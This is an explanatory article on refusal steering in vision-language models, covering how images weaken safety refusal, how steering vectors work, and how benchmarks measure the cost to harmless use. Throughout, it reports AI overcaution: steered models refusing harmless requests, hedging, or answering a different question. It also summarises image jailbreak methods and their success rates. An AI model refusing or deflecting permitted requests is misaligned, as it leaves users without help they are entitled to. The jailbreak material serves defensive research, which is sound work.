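# The cost of refusal steering on harmless images in vision-language models

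## How a vision-language model is steered towards refusal

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can ask it about a chart or a photograph. Developers train the underlying language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but this training is often much less effective when a request includes an image. Refusal steering is one remedy. It changes the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers fixed in training), so that the model declines more harmful requests. The same change can make the model decline harmless requests or answer them worse.

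### From an image to activations

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a small connecting network, and a language model that holds nearly all of the weights. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many steering papers use, processes an image. The software makes the image square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The connecting network then maps each vector to the length that the language model expects, which produces the visual tokens. For text, the model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The language model receives the visual and text tokens as one sequence.

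Each visual token carries information about its own part of the picture, although it does not stand for a word. Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens covering one object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 on average, with an uninformative average token. The model then stopped naming the object in 72% of the cases where it had named it in its description before. Newer models encode the image differently. InternVL3.5 compresses a larger image into 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token and also adds visual information directly inside the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

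Those layers are where steering happens. A language model is a stack of them, and each layer updates the vector of every token by adding two terms to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer gathers from the other tokens available to it, and f(l) is the output of a further computation on that token alone. The vector h(l), called the token's activation or hidden state at layer l, contains thousands of numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last token's final activation, so researchers who want to know whether a model is about to refuse usually look at the last token, often in the middle layers.

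### Why an image weakens refusal

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an image weakens refusal on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious text requests, each paired with a harmless image that the model does not need to answer it. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the requests with their images, 56.87% with a blank image and 1.91% with the text alone, as judged by a second language model. Because a blank image raised the rate almost as much as the original images did, the content of the images cannot account for most of the increase. On a second set, 330 prompts that people had written to defeat refusal in text, the gap was smaller, with unsafe answers to 21.52% of prompts with an image and 12.73% without.

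LLaVA's language model kept its safety training when its developers taught it to handle images, but that training fails to take effect when an image is present. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes how LLaVA is trained in two stages. In the first, the developers train only the connecting network and freeze the rest. In the second, they train the connecting network and the language model together on questions and answers about images, which could in principle overwrite a habit of refusing. But the language model in Liu and colleagues' test had been through both stages, and it still refused nearly all the text-only requests.

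A second explanation is that developers include too few harmful image requests in safety training. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, grant that this matters but object that it doesn't explain why a model that firmly refuses a request in text complies with the same request in another form. Both points seem right. In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, further safety training with images lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's 61.53% to 2.03% or less, so the missing data would have helped. How the lack of that data affects the model internally is a separate question, which can be partly answered by examining activations.

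Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, compared requests that contained an image with versions in which a caption replaced the image. For each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe requests by the last token's activation. The classifier reached about 90% accuracy on text in the middle layers, but only about 65% on image requests. When trained on text and tested on image requests, it labelled about 95% of the safe requests and about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The image had moved the activations of harmful requests to the side where harmless text normally lies. Requests that got past the model's refusals had moved furthest in that direction.

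Guo and colleagues found a related pattern in newer models that take audio as well as images. The direction that separates refusal from compliance in text also exists for other kinds of input, but the further an input's activations drift from those of its text counterpart, the less refused and answered harmful requests separate along that direction. When they subtracted the estimated drift from the activations, the models complied with fewer harmful requests. They had constructed the drift vector at right angles to the refusal direction, so subtracting it did not directly push the activations towards refusal. This is better evidence than the correlations that drift causes models to comply with harmful requests.

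The direction in which an image moves an activation is less settled. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 both safe and unsafe images align with the refusal direction, which looks like the opposite of what Zou and colleagues saw. But the two studies used different models, tasks and measures. D'Incà and colleagues had the model caption images and measured the angle between an activation and the refusal direction, whereas Zou and colleagues checked which side of a text-derived boundary an activation fell on. A large component common to all images could produce either result. In both cases the image moves the activation for reasons that have little to do with harm, which makes a direction learned from text less reliable for identifying the image requests the model should refuse.

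A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) sorts image jailbreaks into two families. One family is perturbation-based attacks, in which the attacker makes small calculated changes to the pixels that raise the probability of a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, on the open model Qwen2-VL without any defence. The ASR was 0% with ordinary images and 67.27% with images in which no pixel had changed by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255.

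In structured attacks, the attacker puts the harmful content in the picture, as typed words or a generated illustration, and keeps the accompanying text bland. The text may ask how to make "this product" while the picture shows a bomb. On MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 prohibited scenarios, Zou and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) for LLaVA-1.5-7B of 49.2% when the harmful request came as text, 69.3% when it came as typed words in an image, and 45.4% when it came as a generated illustration alone.

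### The steering vector and the update

If refusal corresponds to a direction in activation space, one can push a model's activations along it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such directions in 13 open, text-only chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this for every layer and several token positions, and kept the vector that worked best on a small validation set. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions, and erasing its direction from the activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Together, these results indicate that the direction helps cause refusals.

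Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, give the version for VLMs. One gathers inputs with images, sorts them by whether the model refused or answered, and computes at a chosen layer

r = (mean activation of the refused inputs) − (mean activation of the answered inputs).

The result r is the steering vector. The inputs used to compute it form the calibration set, which researchers should keep separate from the test inputs. The choice of calibration inputs affects what r represents. Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful with harmless requests, so their vector may also reflect other differences between them, such as subject matter. Guo and colleagues use only harmful requests and contrast those the model refused with those it answered, which should bring the vector closer to representing refusal itself.

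*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one direction is enough to steer refusals that come from safety training, and that several distinct directions give comparable control. However, even a combination of five directions did not reliably capture refusal in general contexts.

The plain steering update is

h′ = h + λr.

Here h is the model's activation at the chosen layer, r is the steering vector for that layer, and λ is the steering strength, which sets how far to move h (zero leaves it unchanged). The remaining layers then use the sum h′ in place of h.

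Suppose, for example, that an activation had only two numbers. Two refused calibration requests have activations (4, 4) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 3). Two answered ones have (0, 1) and (2, −1), with mean (1, 0). Then r = (5, 3) − (1, 0) = (4, 3), a vector of length 5. Dividing r by its length gives (0.8, 0.6), so an activation's position along r is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The refused mean scores 5.8 and the answered mean 0.8. The halfway point, 3.3, can stand in for the boundary between refusing and answering, though a real model has no such sharp boundary.

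Now a harmful request arrives with an image, and its activation is (2, 1). It scores 2.2, on the answering side. With λ = 0.5 the update gives

h′ = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (4, 3) = (4, 2.5),

which scores 4.7, and the model refuses. The score has risen by 2.5, half the length of r. It would have risen by 2.5 from any other starting point.

Papers differ in how they scale the vector and where they apply it, so steering strengths are hard to compare across papers. Arditi and colleagues add the full difference of means at every token position of one layer. In a VLM, that would include the hundreds of positions that hold the image. Wang and colleagues rescale their vector to length one and steer only the generated tokens. D'Incà and colleagues intervene only at the first generated token, reasoning that it largely determines the rest of the answer.

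### Adding refusal and subtracting harm

The update above adds a refusal direction. The other form of refusal steering subtracts a harmful one:

h′ = h − α v/‖v‖,

where v is a vector that represents harmful compliance, ‖v‖ is its length and α is the steering strength. If v pointed exactly opposite to r, the two forms would coincide: in the example, v = (−4, −3) and α = 2.5 again turn (2, 1) into (4, 2.5). In practice researchers build v from other material, and it points elsewhere. Wang and colleagues start from 16 images that they have perturbed to cause jailbreaks. They hide random subsets of the visual tokens, record how much each subset changes the probability of a compliant answer, and so estimate which tokens do most of the damage. The vector v is the average difference between the activation with the image intact and the activation with those tokens hidden.

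Refusal vectors built from text carry over to images, but imperfectly. Wang and colleagues chose images instead because they judged that text-derived vectors do not work well enough as a defence for VLMs. Their results partly support this. On Qwen2-VL, under the attack described above, a refusal vector from text cut the ASR from 67.27% to 29.09%, while their own method, which also adjusts its strength to the input, cut it to 6.06%. D'Incà and colleagues later found that text-derived directions made three newer models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones at the great majority of layers.

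Both forms avoid further training. Training a VLM to refuse requires computing power and a set of harmful image requests with suitable answers, which are harder to collect than harmful text. A steering vector needs a modest calibration set and some runs of the finished model. Applying it takes an addition at one or a few layers, and the operator can remove it by setting the strength to zero. Other defences that avoid training, such as having the model inspect its own draft answer, often require the model to generate more than one response per request.

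This simple update also changes the activations of harmless requests, because the operator fixes λ and r in advance and neither depends on whether the request is harmful. Wang and colleagues object that plain steering "unconditionally alters the activation". In the worked example, a harmless question about a photograph has activation (1, 1) and scores 1.4, so the model would answer it. The same update moves the activation to (3, 2.5), which scores 3.9, and the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues saw something similar when they added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, a text model, and asked it for three benefits of yoga for physical health. The model refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

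## What counts as a harmless image and what counts as a cost

When the steered Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, the damage was obvious because the user got no answer. Steering can also make the answer to a harmless request worse without causing a refusal, and a test that counts only refusals misses that damage. A test's result also depends on which harmless requests it includes, since a model may handle holiday photographs well and still refuse to discuss a poster against domestic violence.

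### Four costs

Suppose a photograph shows a cook slicing onions with a large knife. One user makes a captioning request ("Describe this photo"). Another asks a visual question ("How many onions are on the board?"), and the right answer is four. The table gives invented examples of how a steered model could fail at each task.

| Cost | Reply to the captioning request | Reply to the visual question |
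|---|---|---|
| False refusal | An apology and nothing else | An apology and nothing else |
| Hedged or partial answer | A description of the kitchen that leaves out the cook and the knife | A warning about blades, then "several" |
| Wrong or poorer answer | "A man painting at a table" | "Two" |
| Fluent answer to a different question | A recipe for onion soup | Advice on how to hold a knife |

The first cost one would expect from steering a model towards refusal is false refusal, which many papers call over-refusal. When D'Incà and colleagues steered Gemma 3 at its tenth layer, the model refused to caption 96.4% of the safe images they gave it.

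Hedged answers are harder to score. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures false refusals on the harmless part of VLGuard, a safety dataset for VLMs. It uses the dataset's own detector, which searches answers for a fixed list of phrases. The list includes "I cannot" but also "self-care" and "harm reduction", so the detector can count a cautious but helpful answer as a refusal. The paper therefore treats its rates as upper bounds. But the detector can also miss refusals that use none of the listed phrases, so the true rates could in principle be higher.

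A capability loss occurs when the model attempts a request but does it worse than it would have without steering. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from false refusal, since refused questions and wrong answers both score zero. When D'Incà and colleagues increased the steering strength, accuracy fell on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult image questions, because the models refused more questions and, at higher strengths, because their general ability declined.

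A fluent answer to a different question is the easiest cost to overlook. When Wang and colleagues asked a steered Qwen2-VL to continue a vulgar mock dictionary entry, it replied that the phrase was not a complete sentence and asked for more context. That request was not harmless, so the deflection may be welcome. The same reply to a harmless request would be a cost, and a list of refusal phrases would miss it because it contains no apology.

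Benchmarks classify these costs differently. In *MOSSBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, and general guidance that does not address the question as refusal. Under their rules, the knife advice in the table is a refusal and the wrong number of onions is not a failure. *CSR-Bench* (2026) measures both whether the model refused and whether it gave a helpful answer that fits the image and text together, so it should catch more of these costs.

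Some replies that look like refusals are correct. For example, a model asked to count onions that are outside the frame should say that it cannot. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies harmless questions that the picture cannot answer, and separates this kind of refusal from refusal on safety grounds. In one condition, the model receives an instruction about harmful requests but only harmless questions, so a safety refusal there means that the instruction is affecting questions it should not. A test of steering needs the same distinction, or it will count correct refusals as costs.

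### Four kinds of harmless request

The simplest harmless request combines an ordinary photo with an ordinary question, such as a street scene and a question about the colour of a bus. Most everyday requests are probably of this kind, so even a small rise in refusals here would affect many people. They are also the easiest to recognise as harmless, so a steering method that doesn't increase refusals on them may still cause a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

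One such request pairs an alarming-looking image with a harmless question. Li, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a zoo exhibit with a model dinosaur, where the dinosaur is irrelevant to the user's question. Another of their images is a poster that puts a prohibition sign over a man threatening a woman. The poster opposes the violence it shows, but a model that responds to the scene and not the sign will refuse to discuss it.

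*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) isolates the effect of the image by keeping the request fixed. Each of 18 VLMs is asked to describe an image that contains a written instruction, either harmful ("How to make a bomb?") or harmless ("How to make a cake?"). With harmless instructions, 17 of the models refused less than 2% of the time, and LLaMA-4-Scout refused 12.7% of the time. With harmful instructions, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1, although nobody had asked the models to carry out the instruction.

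Not all of those refusals should count as costs. Repeating harmful text can spread it, and Ren and colleagues think the best reply describes the background, font and layout, warns the user, and withholds the harmful words. Out of context, that reply would look like a hedged answer. Their human baseline scores 100% on both this ideal reply and refusal, so their refusal category must include the reply they want. Images with harmful text are therefore borderline cases of harmless use, and the dinosaur is a cleaner test.

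In other harmless requests, the question sounds alarming. A user might send a picture of weeds and ask how to kill them. In an example from Li, Zhou and colleagues, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage". Models often took "it" to mean the girl. CSR-Bench has 296 harmless traps, which are image-text pairs of 16 types, including violent idioms, professional jargon, and questions about disturbing events in history. XSTest, which several steering papers use, contains similar requests in text alone.

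Finally, the image may determine whether a request is harmless. "How can I make the item in the image?" is a carpentry question when the picture shows a chair and a request for weapons instructions when it shows a bomb. A method that uses only the text, or only detects that an image is present, must treat both cases alike. To steer only the harmful request, a method has to use some part of the activation that reflects what the picture shows, and whether models have such a signal is an empirical question.

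### The "benign image" rows

The literature also uses "benign" for something that is not harmless use, and the main safety tables of two steering methods are easy to misread as a result. The methods are ASTRA, from Wang and colleagues, and NullSteer, from Zhu and colleagues. For each model, both papers report a row labelled "Benign image", with identical figures:

| Model | Toxicity score, "Benign image" | ASR, "Benign image" |
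|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.65% | 24.55% |
| Qwen2-VL | 38.52% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.00% | 13.64% |

These images are benign only in the sense that no attacker has altered their pixels. The toxicity test uses 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. The jailbreak test uses 110 harmful requests from AdvBench and Anthropic-HHH, so its percentages measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, not how often it wrongly refuses a harmless request. MiniGPT-4's 24.55% corresponds to 27 harmful answers, and Qwen2-VL's 0.00% means that it gave none.

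The "benign" row is a useful reference point for the attack, but it doesn't measure harmless use. With no defence, altering the images raises MiniGPT-4's ASR from 24.55% to 44.55% at the smallest perturbation tested. ASTRA lowers that 44.55% to 9.09%, well under the "benign" figure, but this doesn't show that the steered model behaves better than it does in normal operation, since a model that refused every request would reach 0%.

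These tables also leave out steered models given an unaltered image, so they do not show how steering affects harmful requests without a pixel attack. In NullSteer, Zhu and colleagues also use "benign" in a second sense, for image-text pairs in which both parts are harmless. They use these pairs to work out which directions to leave alone. Both papers test harmless use in separate tables, with samples from the image benchmarks MM-Vet and MMBench and with XSTest's safe text prompts.

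### How often unsteered models already refuse

Safety training already causes some false refusals before anyone adds a steering vector. MOSSBench was the first benchmark to measure them for VLMs. Li, Zhou and colleagues had language models write scenarios, found or generated matching pictures, and removed the unnatural or harmful cases by hand. The result was 300 image-question pairs, 100 for each of three triggers:

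- exaggerated risk, in which something looks dangerous and is not, such as the dinosaur;
- negated harm, in which the image opposes the harm it depicts, such as the poster;
- counterintuitive interpretation, in which the model must read a harmless request in an unlikely way to find harm in it, such as the parrot and the cage.

Five crowd workers then rated each sample. The average harmfulness rating was 1.84 on a scale from 1 to 5, but for 9% of the samples most of them thought an AI could not answer without providing harmful content. Unless Li, Zhou and colleagues removed those samples, a few of the refusals they counted may be defensible.

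The study tested 20 models and measured refusal rates by human judgement. Claude 3 Opus refused 76.33% of the questions through its website and 30.67% through the API, while GPT-4V refused 2%. Open models refused between 0.67% and 16%, with LLaVA-1.5-7B at 6.67%. These models date from 2024, so the rates are now out of date. The pattern across triggers is more useful. On its website, Claude 3 Opus refused 46% of the exaggerated-risk questions but 95% of those with negated harm, a difference that the average over all 300 questions doesn't show.

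To find out why the models refused, Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested Claude 3 Opus and Gemini on 30 questions that had triggered refusals, ten per trigger. They first gave the models a correct caption written by a person, then added an explanation of what the user wanted. For exaggerated risk, the caption often removed much of the problem, which suggests that the models had misread the picture, for example by mistaking a toy gun for a real one. For the other two triggers, the models mostly still refused even with both the caption and the explanation. The sample is small, but the distinction matters for steering, because pushing a model further towards refusal can make an already overcautious decision worse and cannot correct a misread picture.

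A newer benchmark, VISAFE-EVAL, varies the image and the question separately. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. For each of 472 harmful intents, they combined eight image conditions with three query types, giving about 11,300 samples per model. The query was a harmful request, a harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the picture. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal.

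The harmless questions came from Dolly-15k, a set of general instructions, and were unrelated to the images. The table gives their refusal rates, and the means are simple averages of the ten published rates.

| Image sent with the harmless question | Lowest of ten models | Mean | Highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 0.9% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Blank white image | 0.9% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
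| Random noise | 1.3% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary photograph | 2.2% | 13.9% | 37.1% |
| Harmful image | 3.5% | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| Harmful request as typed words | 10.6% | 29.2% | 59.9% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusal, since nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of harmless questions that came with one. That is fair as a statement about safety. Every model refused at least 67.8% of harmful questions under every image condition, so the text evidently matters more than the image. But for a user with a harmless question, an 18% refusal rate is high, and it is seven times the rate without an image.

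An ordinary photograph accounts for almost three-quarters of that rise. For Gemma-4-31B and InternVL3.5-8B, it drew slightly more refusals than a harmful image did. The mismatch between question and picture may be the reason. A random photograph of everyday life shows no danger to react to, and a blank image raises the rate much less, so visual tokens alone don't explain the rise. A model that receives a photo of a bus and an unrelated general question might reply that the image does not contain the answer, and the judge might record this as a refusal. If so, part of the rate reflects confusion rather than excessive caution. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge a separate prompt for unnecessary refusals, but they relied on a single judge model and acknowledge that its biases may shift the absolute rates.

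Neither benchmark gives the refusal rate for an ordinary photo with a question about it. The questions in VISAFE-EVAL do not fit the pictures. Those in MOSSBench do, but the material was chosen to provoke refusals. The closest figures come from Ren and colleagues, who found that nearly all models refused less than 2% of harmless written instructions. That suggests a low starting rate when the request is plain and nothing in the image is alarming, though a picture of typed words is a limited substitute for a photograph.

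### Measuring from the starting rate

Suppose a steered model refuses 20% of harmless questions accompanied by ordinary photographs. If the model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which refused 18.4% of them in VISAFE-EVAL without steering, steering has added 1.6 percentage points. If it is GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused 2.2%, steering has added 17.8 points. Measuring the effect of steering therefore requires the unsteered refusal rate as well as the steered one. Capability loss also has to be measured against the unsteered model, because every model gets some questions wrong without steering.

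The difference between two refusal rates can understate how many harmless requests a model refuses because of steering. If a model refuses 18 of 100 harmless requests without steering and 30 with it, the net rise is 12. But if steering also made the model answer 3 of the requests it used to refuse, it now refuses 15 that it used to answer, or 18% of the 82 it answered before. A paper that compares the replies request by request can report both the net rise and the number of new refusals, but readers can calculate only the net rise from two totals.

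The comparison also has to hold everything else fixed. Claude 3 Opus refused more than twice as often on its website as through the API, possibly because of extra filters, and Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more when a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) emphasized safety. The grader has to stay the same too. On MOSSBench, human raters found that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 6.67% of the time, while GPT-4V found 12.33% on the same questions. A study that used the human figure as its baseline and GPT-4V to grade the steered model could report a cost of more than five percentage points even if steering had no effect.

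## How papers measure safety against usefulness

Papers on refusal steering usually report how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests and how well it handles harmless ones, both with and without steering. A method looks good when harmful answers become rare and the score on harmless requests barely changes. The strength of that evidence depends on the harmless test, and common tests miss several of steering's possible side effects.

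### The usual protocol

The evaluation of ASTRA is typical. Wang and colleagues pair each of 110 harmful requests with one of 30 perturbed images. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, labels each answer harmful or not, and the share labeled harmful is the attack success rate (ASR). In a separate toxicity test, the classifier Detoxify rates each continuation from 0 to 1. The toxicity score is the average rating, so a score of 30% does not mean that 30% of the answers were toxic. To test harmless use, they take 100 questions from MM-Vet, 200 from MMBench and 250 prompts from XSTest.

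Wang and colleagues choose the steering strength on a validation set with its own images, harmful requests and benchmark questions, settling on values between 5 and 15 depending on the model and the attack. They describe the criterion only as a balance between defence and utility, so a reader cannot tell how much accuracy they would give up for a given fall in ASR. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, which covers text models, Goyal and Daumé pick the strength that maximises compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones on the validation set. This rule gives a point of each equal weight, which is open to dispute, but readers can see the trade-off.

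A validation set matters because a steering strength chosen on the test questions will look better on them than on new ones. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo et al., 2025) proposes MoRAS, which scales the steering by the request's estimated risk. Two of its parameters were set by sweeping them on five attack benchmarks and MM-Vet, the same benchmarks used for the main results. The resulting bias may be small, since one of the parameters made almost no difference beyond a certain value, but a separate validation set would have removed the doubt.

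### What the benchmarks ask

| Benchmark | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 218 open-ended questions about images, covering recognition, reading text, knowledge, spatial awareness, maths and writing | GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1; the score is the average, times 100 |
| MMBench | Single-choice questions about images, covering twenty abilities | Share of correct choices |
| ScienceQA | Over 21,000 multiple-choice questions from school science, some with pictures | Share of correct choices |
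| LLaVA-Bench (COCO) | 90 questions about 30 everyday photographs, a third of which ask for a detailed description | GPT-4 rates each answer against a reference answer |
| XSTest | 250 safe text prompts of ten types that an overcautious model may refuse | Share of prompts that the model answers |

The four image benchmarks differ in how much the model has to write. A multiple-choice question needs only a letter, so a steered model can keep its accuracy while its longer answers get worse. Park and colleagues tested AutoSteer, an earlier method that steers only when a risk score passes a threshold, on the open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Accuracy on ScienceQA, which is multiple choice, went from 94.4% to 94.3%, but the MM-Vet score fell from 52.8 to 47.5 and its writing subscore fell from 44.9 to 38.0.

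MM-Vet's scores for individual skills are coarse. In Park and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 11.5 on maths without a defence and 7.7 under several of the defences. If 26 of MM-Vet's 218 questions involve maths, that gap equals one question.

Captioning is probably among the most common things people ask of a VLM. The standard metric is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same picture, usually an everyday photograph from the COCO dataset. Refusal-steering papers seem not to report it. Wang and colleagues and Park and colleagues give no caption score at all. D'Incà and colleagues counted how often a steered Gemma 3 refused to caption safe images, but that count doesn't measure the quality of the captions it did write. Damage to captions therefore shows up only indirectly, in scores on the open-ended questions of MM-Vet and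 the description questions of LLaVA-Bench (COCO). Neither score distinguishes a caption that leaves out part of the picture, such as a cook and a knife, from one that is only clumsily worded.

### What a good score can hide

XSTest, the usual check for false refusal, contains no images. A VLM that answers a harmless question sent as text may refuse the same question sent with a picture. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, with no steering or other defence in place. They sent 100 harmless prompts that sound harmful, taken from the text benchmark OR-Bench, both alone and with a blank white image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the prompts alone and 63% with the image, and GPT-4o mini went from 12% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. For ordinary instructions that don't sound harmful, adding the image raised the refusal rate by at most two percentage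 points in three of the four hosted models.

Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on the alarming prompts was about 30 points higher with the blank image, while three other open models showed no such effect. The choice of image also mattered, although the image carried no information about the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 34% of the prompts with the blank image and 63% with a clip-art line drawing. An XSTest result is therefore a poor guide to how often a VLM refuses requests in normal use, and a test that attaches one fixed image to every prompt isn't much more reliable.

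Papers sometimes overlook the difference between text-only and image-based tests of over-refusal. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses OR-Bench, a text-only benchmark, to test whether its activation-editing method causes over-rejection of harmless multimodal queries. An image-based test is feasible, though. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), which changes how the model picks its words and leaves the activations alone, reports refusals on MOSSBench alongside its safety results. Two of the rival defences it compares made Idefics, an open VLM, much better at handling unsafe cases but also made it refuse a very large share of MOSSBench's harmless questions.

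General benchmarks include images, but few of their questions look dangerous, so a model can become far too cautious without losing many points. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and colleagues found that AutoSteer lowered the MM-Vet score only from 30.5 to 29.3 and ScienceQA accuracy from 69.5% to 69.1%. But the steered model refused 156 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (62.4%), up from 10 without steering. On the harder OR-Bench prompts, refusals rose from 23.4% to 89.3%.

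A drop in a general score could mean that the model refused more questions or that it got more of them wrong, and the two problems need different fixes. Extra refusals suggest that the steering is too strong for requests near the boundary, whereas misread pictures suggest that the steering vector overlaps with something the model needs to interpret images.

The two are easy to separate if someone looks. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, put 2,000 questions from each of three image benchmarks to three open VLMs. They asked every question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to abstain if the image did not settle the answer. They then sorted the replies by whether the model had answered both times or only without the instruction. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained under the plain wording. Under the cautious wording it abstained on 32% of the questions from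 VQA-v2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, and on 56% of those from POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present. (The paper prints these rates as 0.32 and 0.56 and labels them percentages. Another entry is 0.03, and 0.03% of 2,000 questions is less than one question, so the figures must be proportions.)

That instruction was about uncertainty rather than harm, so the rates do not apply to refusal steering, but a steering paper could use the same design. It could label each reply right, wrong or refused, with and without steering, and publish the counts for all nine pairs of labels.

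Wang and colleagues score XSTest by string matching, which searches answers for refusal phrases and so misses a fluent answer to a different question. In one of their own examples, the steered LLaVA-1.5 was asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices and described a lizard on a tree branch. The same reply to a harmless XSTest prompt would count as compliance. Wang and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, to check that steered answers are still valid text. Perplexity would not flag the lizard description either, because it is fluent.

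Phrase lists also miss soft refusals. Park and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-7B a picture from MM-Vet and asked whether the cat or the dog was larger. With weak steering, the model said the cat was. At a strength of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, it replied that the size was difficult to determine, then suggested that it might be the cat. It apologised and declined only at 0.8. A phrase list would probably record the first refusal at 0.8, although the answer at 0.6 was already useless to someone who wanted to know.

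A second language model can make finer distinctions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which studies text models, uses GPT-4o mini to sort replies to harmless requests into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Under that scheme, the lizard would count as unhelpful compliance and the remark about the cat as a partial refusal. *ReFrame* (2026) has a judge score each reply from 0 to 100 for safety and again for usefulness, and tells it to judge the two separately. A needless refusal can then correctly score 100 for safety and close to 0 for usefulness. Judges have their own biases and cost money. Park and colleagues graded MM-Vet with one version of GPT-4 for their main results and with a cheaper model, GPT-4o, when they tuned the rival methods, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

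### How small a difference the tests can detect

Wang and colleagues reported nine harmless results for ASTRA, covering three models and three benchmarks, and none differed from the unsteered score by more than 2.1 points. Whether that shows a negligible cost depends on how much the scores would move by chance. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is approximately

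√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an MM-Vet score near 33 on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67/100) = 0.047, or 4.7 points. This is an upper estimate because MM-Vet gives partial credit, which makes individual results less extreme than all-or-nothing marking would. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a model that scored 33 might score from 24 to 42 on another 100 questions of the same kind.

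The table applies the formula to ASTRA's test sizes, using scores close to those of LLaVA-1.5 and an ASR of 10%. The last column is for a paired comparison.

| Test | Items | Value of one item | Standard error | Smallest detectable paired change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet, score 33 | 100 | 1.0 point | 4.7 points | 6.0 points |
| MMBench, score 73 | 200 | 0.5 points | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |
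| XSTest, score 98 | 250 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Jailbreak requests, ASR 10% | 110 | 0.9 points | 2.9 points | 5.5 points |

The steered and unsteered models answer the same questions, so a paired comparison counts noise only from questions whose result changes. If steering turns five right answers wrong and three wrong answers right, the score falls by two points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the models answered different questions, both standard errors would count, and the standard error of the difference on MM-Vet would be about 6.6 points. A measured loss of two points would then be consistent with a true loss of fifteen or a gain of eleven.

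If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five against three would have a probability of 0.73 under the exact McNemar test. Six changes that all go the same way give p = 0.03, and five give p = 0.06, so at the usual 5% threshold the test cannot detect a net change of fewer than six questions. The last column is based on this minimum and, for MM-Vet, assumes that answers are simply right or wrong. None of ASTRA's nine differences reaches the figure in that column, and the 0.4-point rise on XSTest for Qwen2-VL amounts to a single prompt. The results are consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of a few points that these samples were too small to detect.

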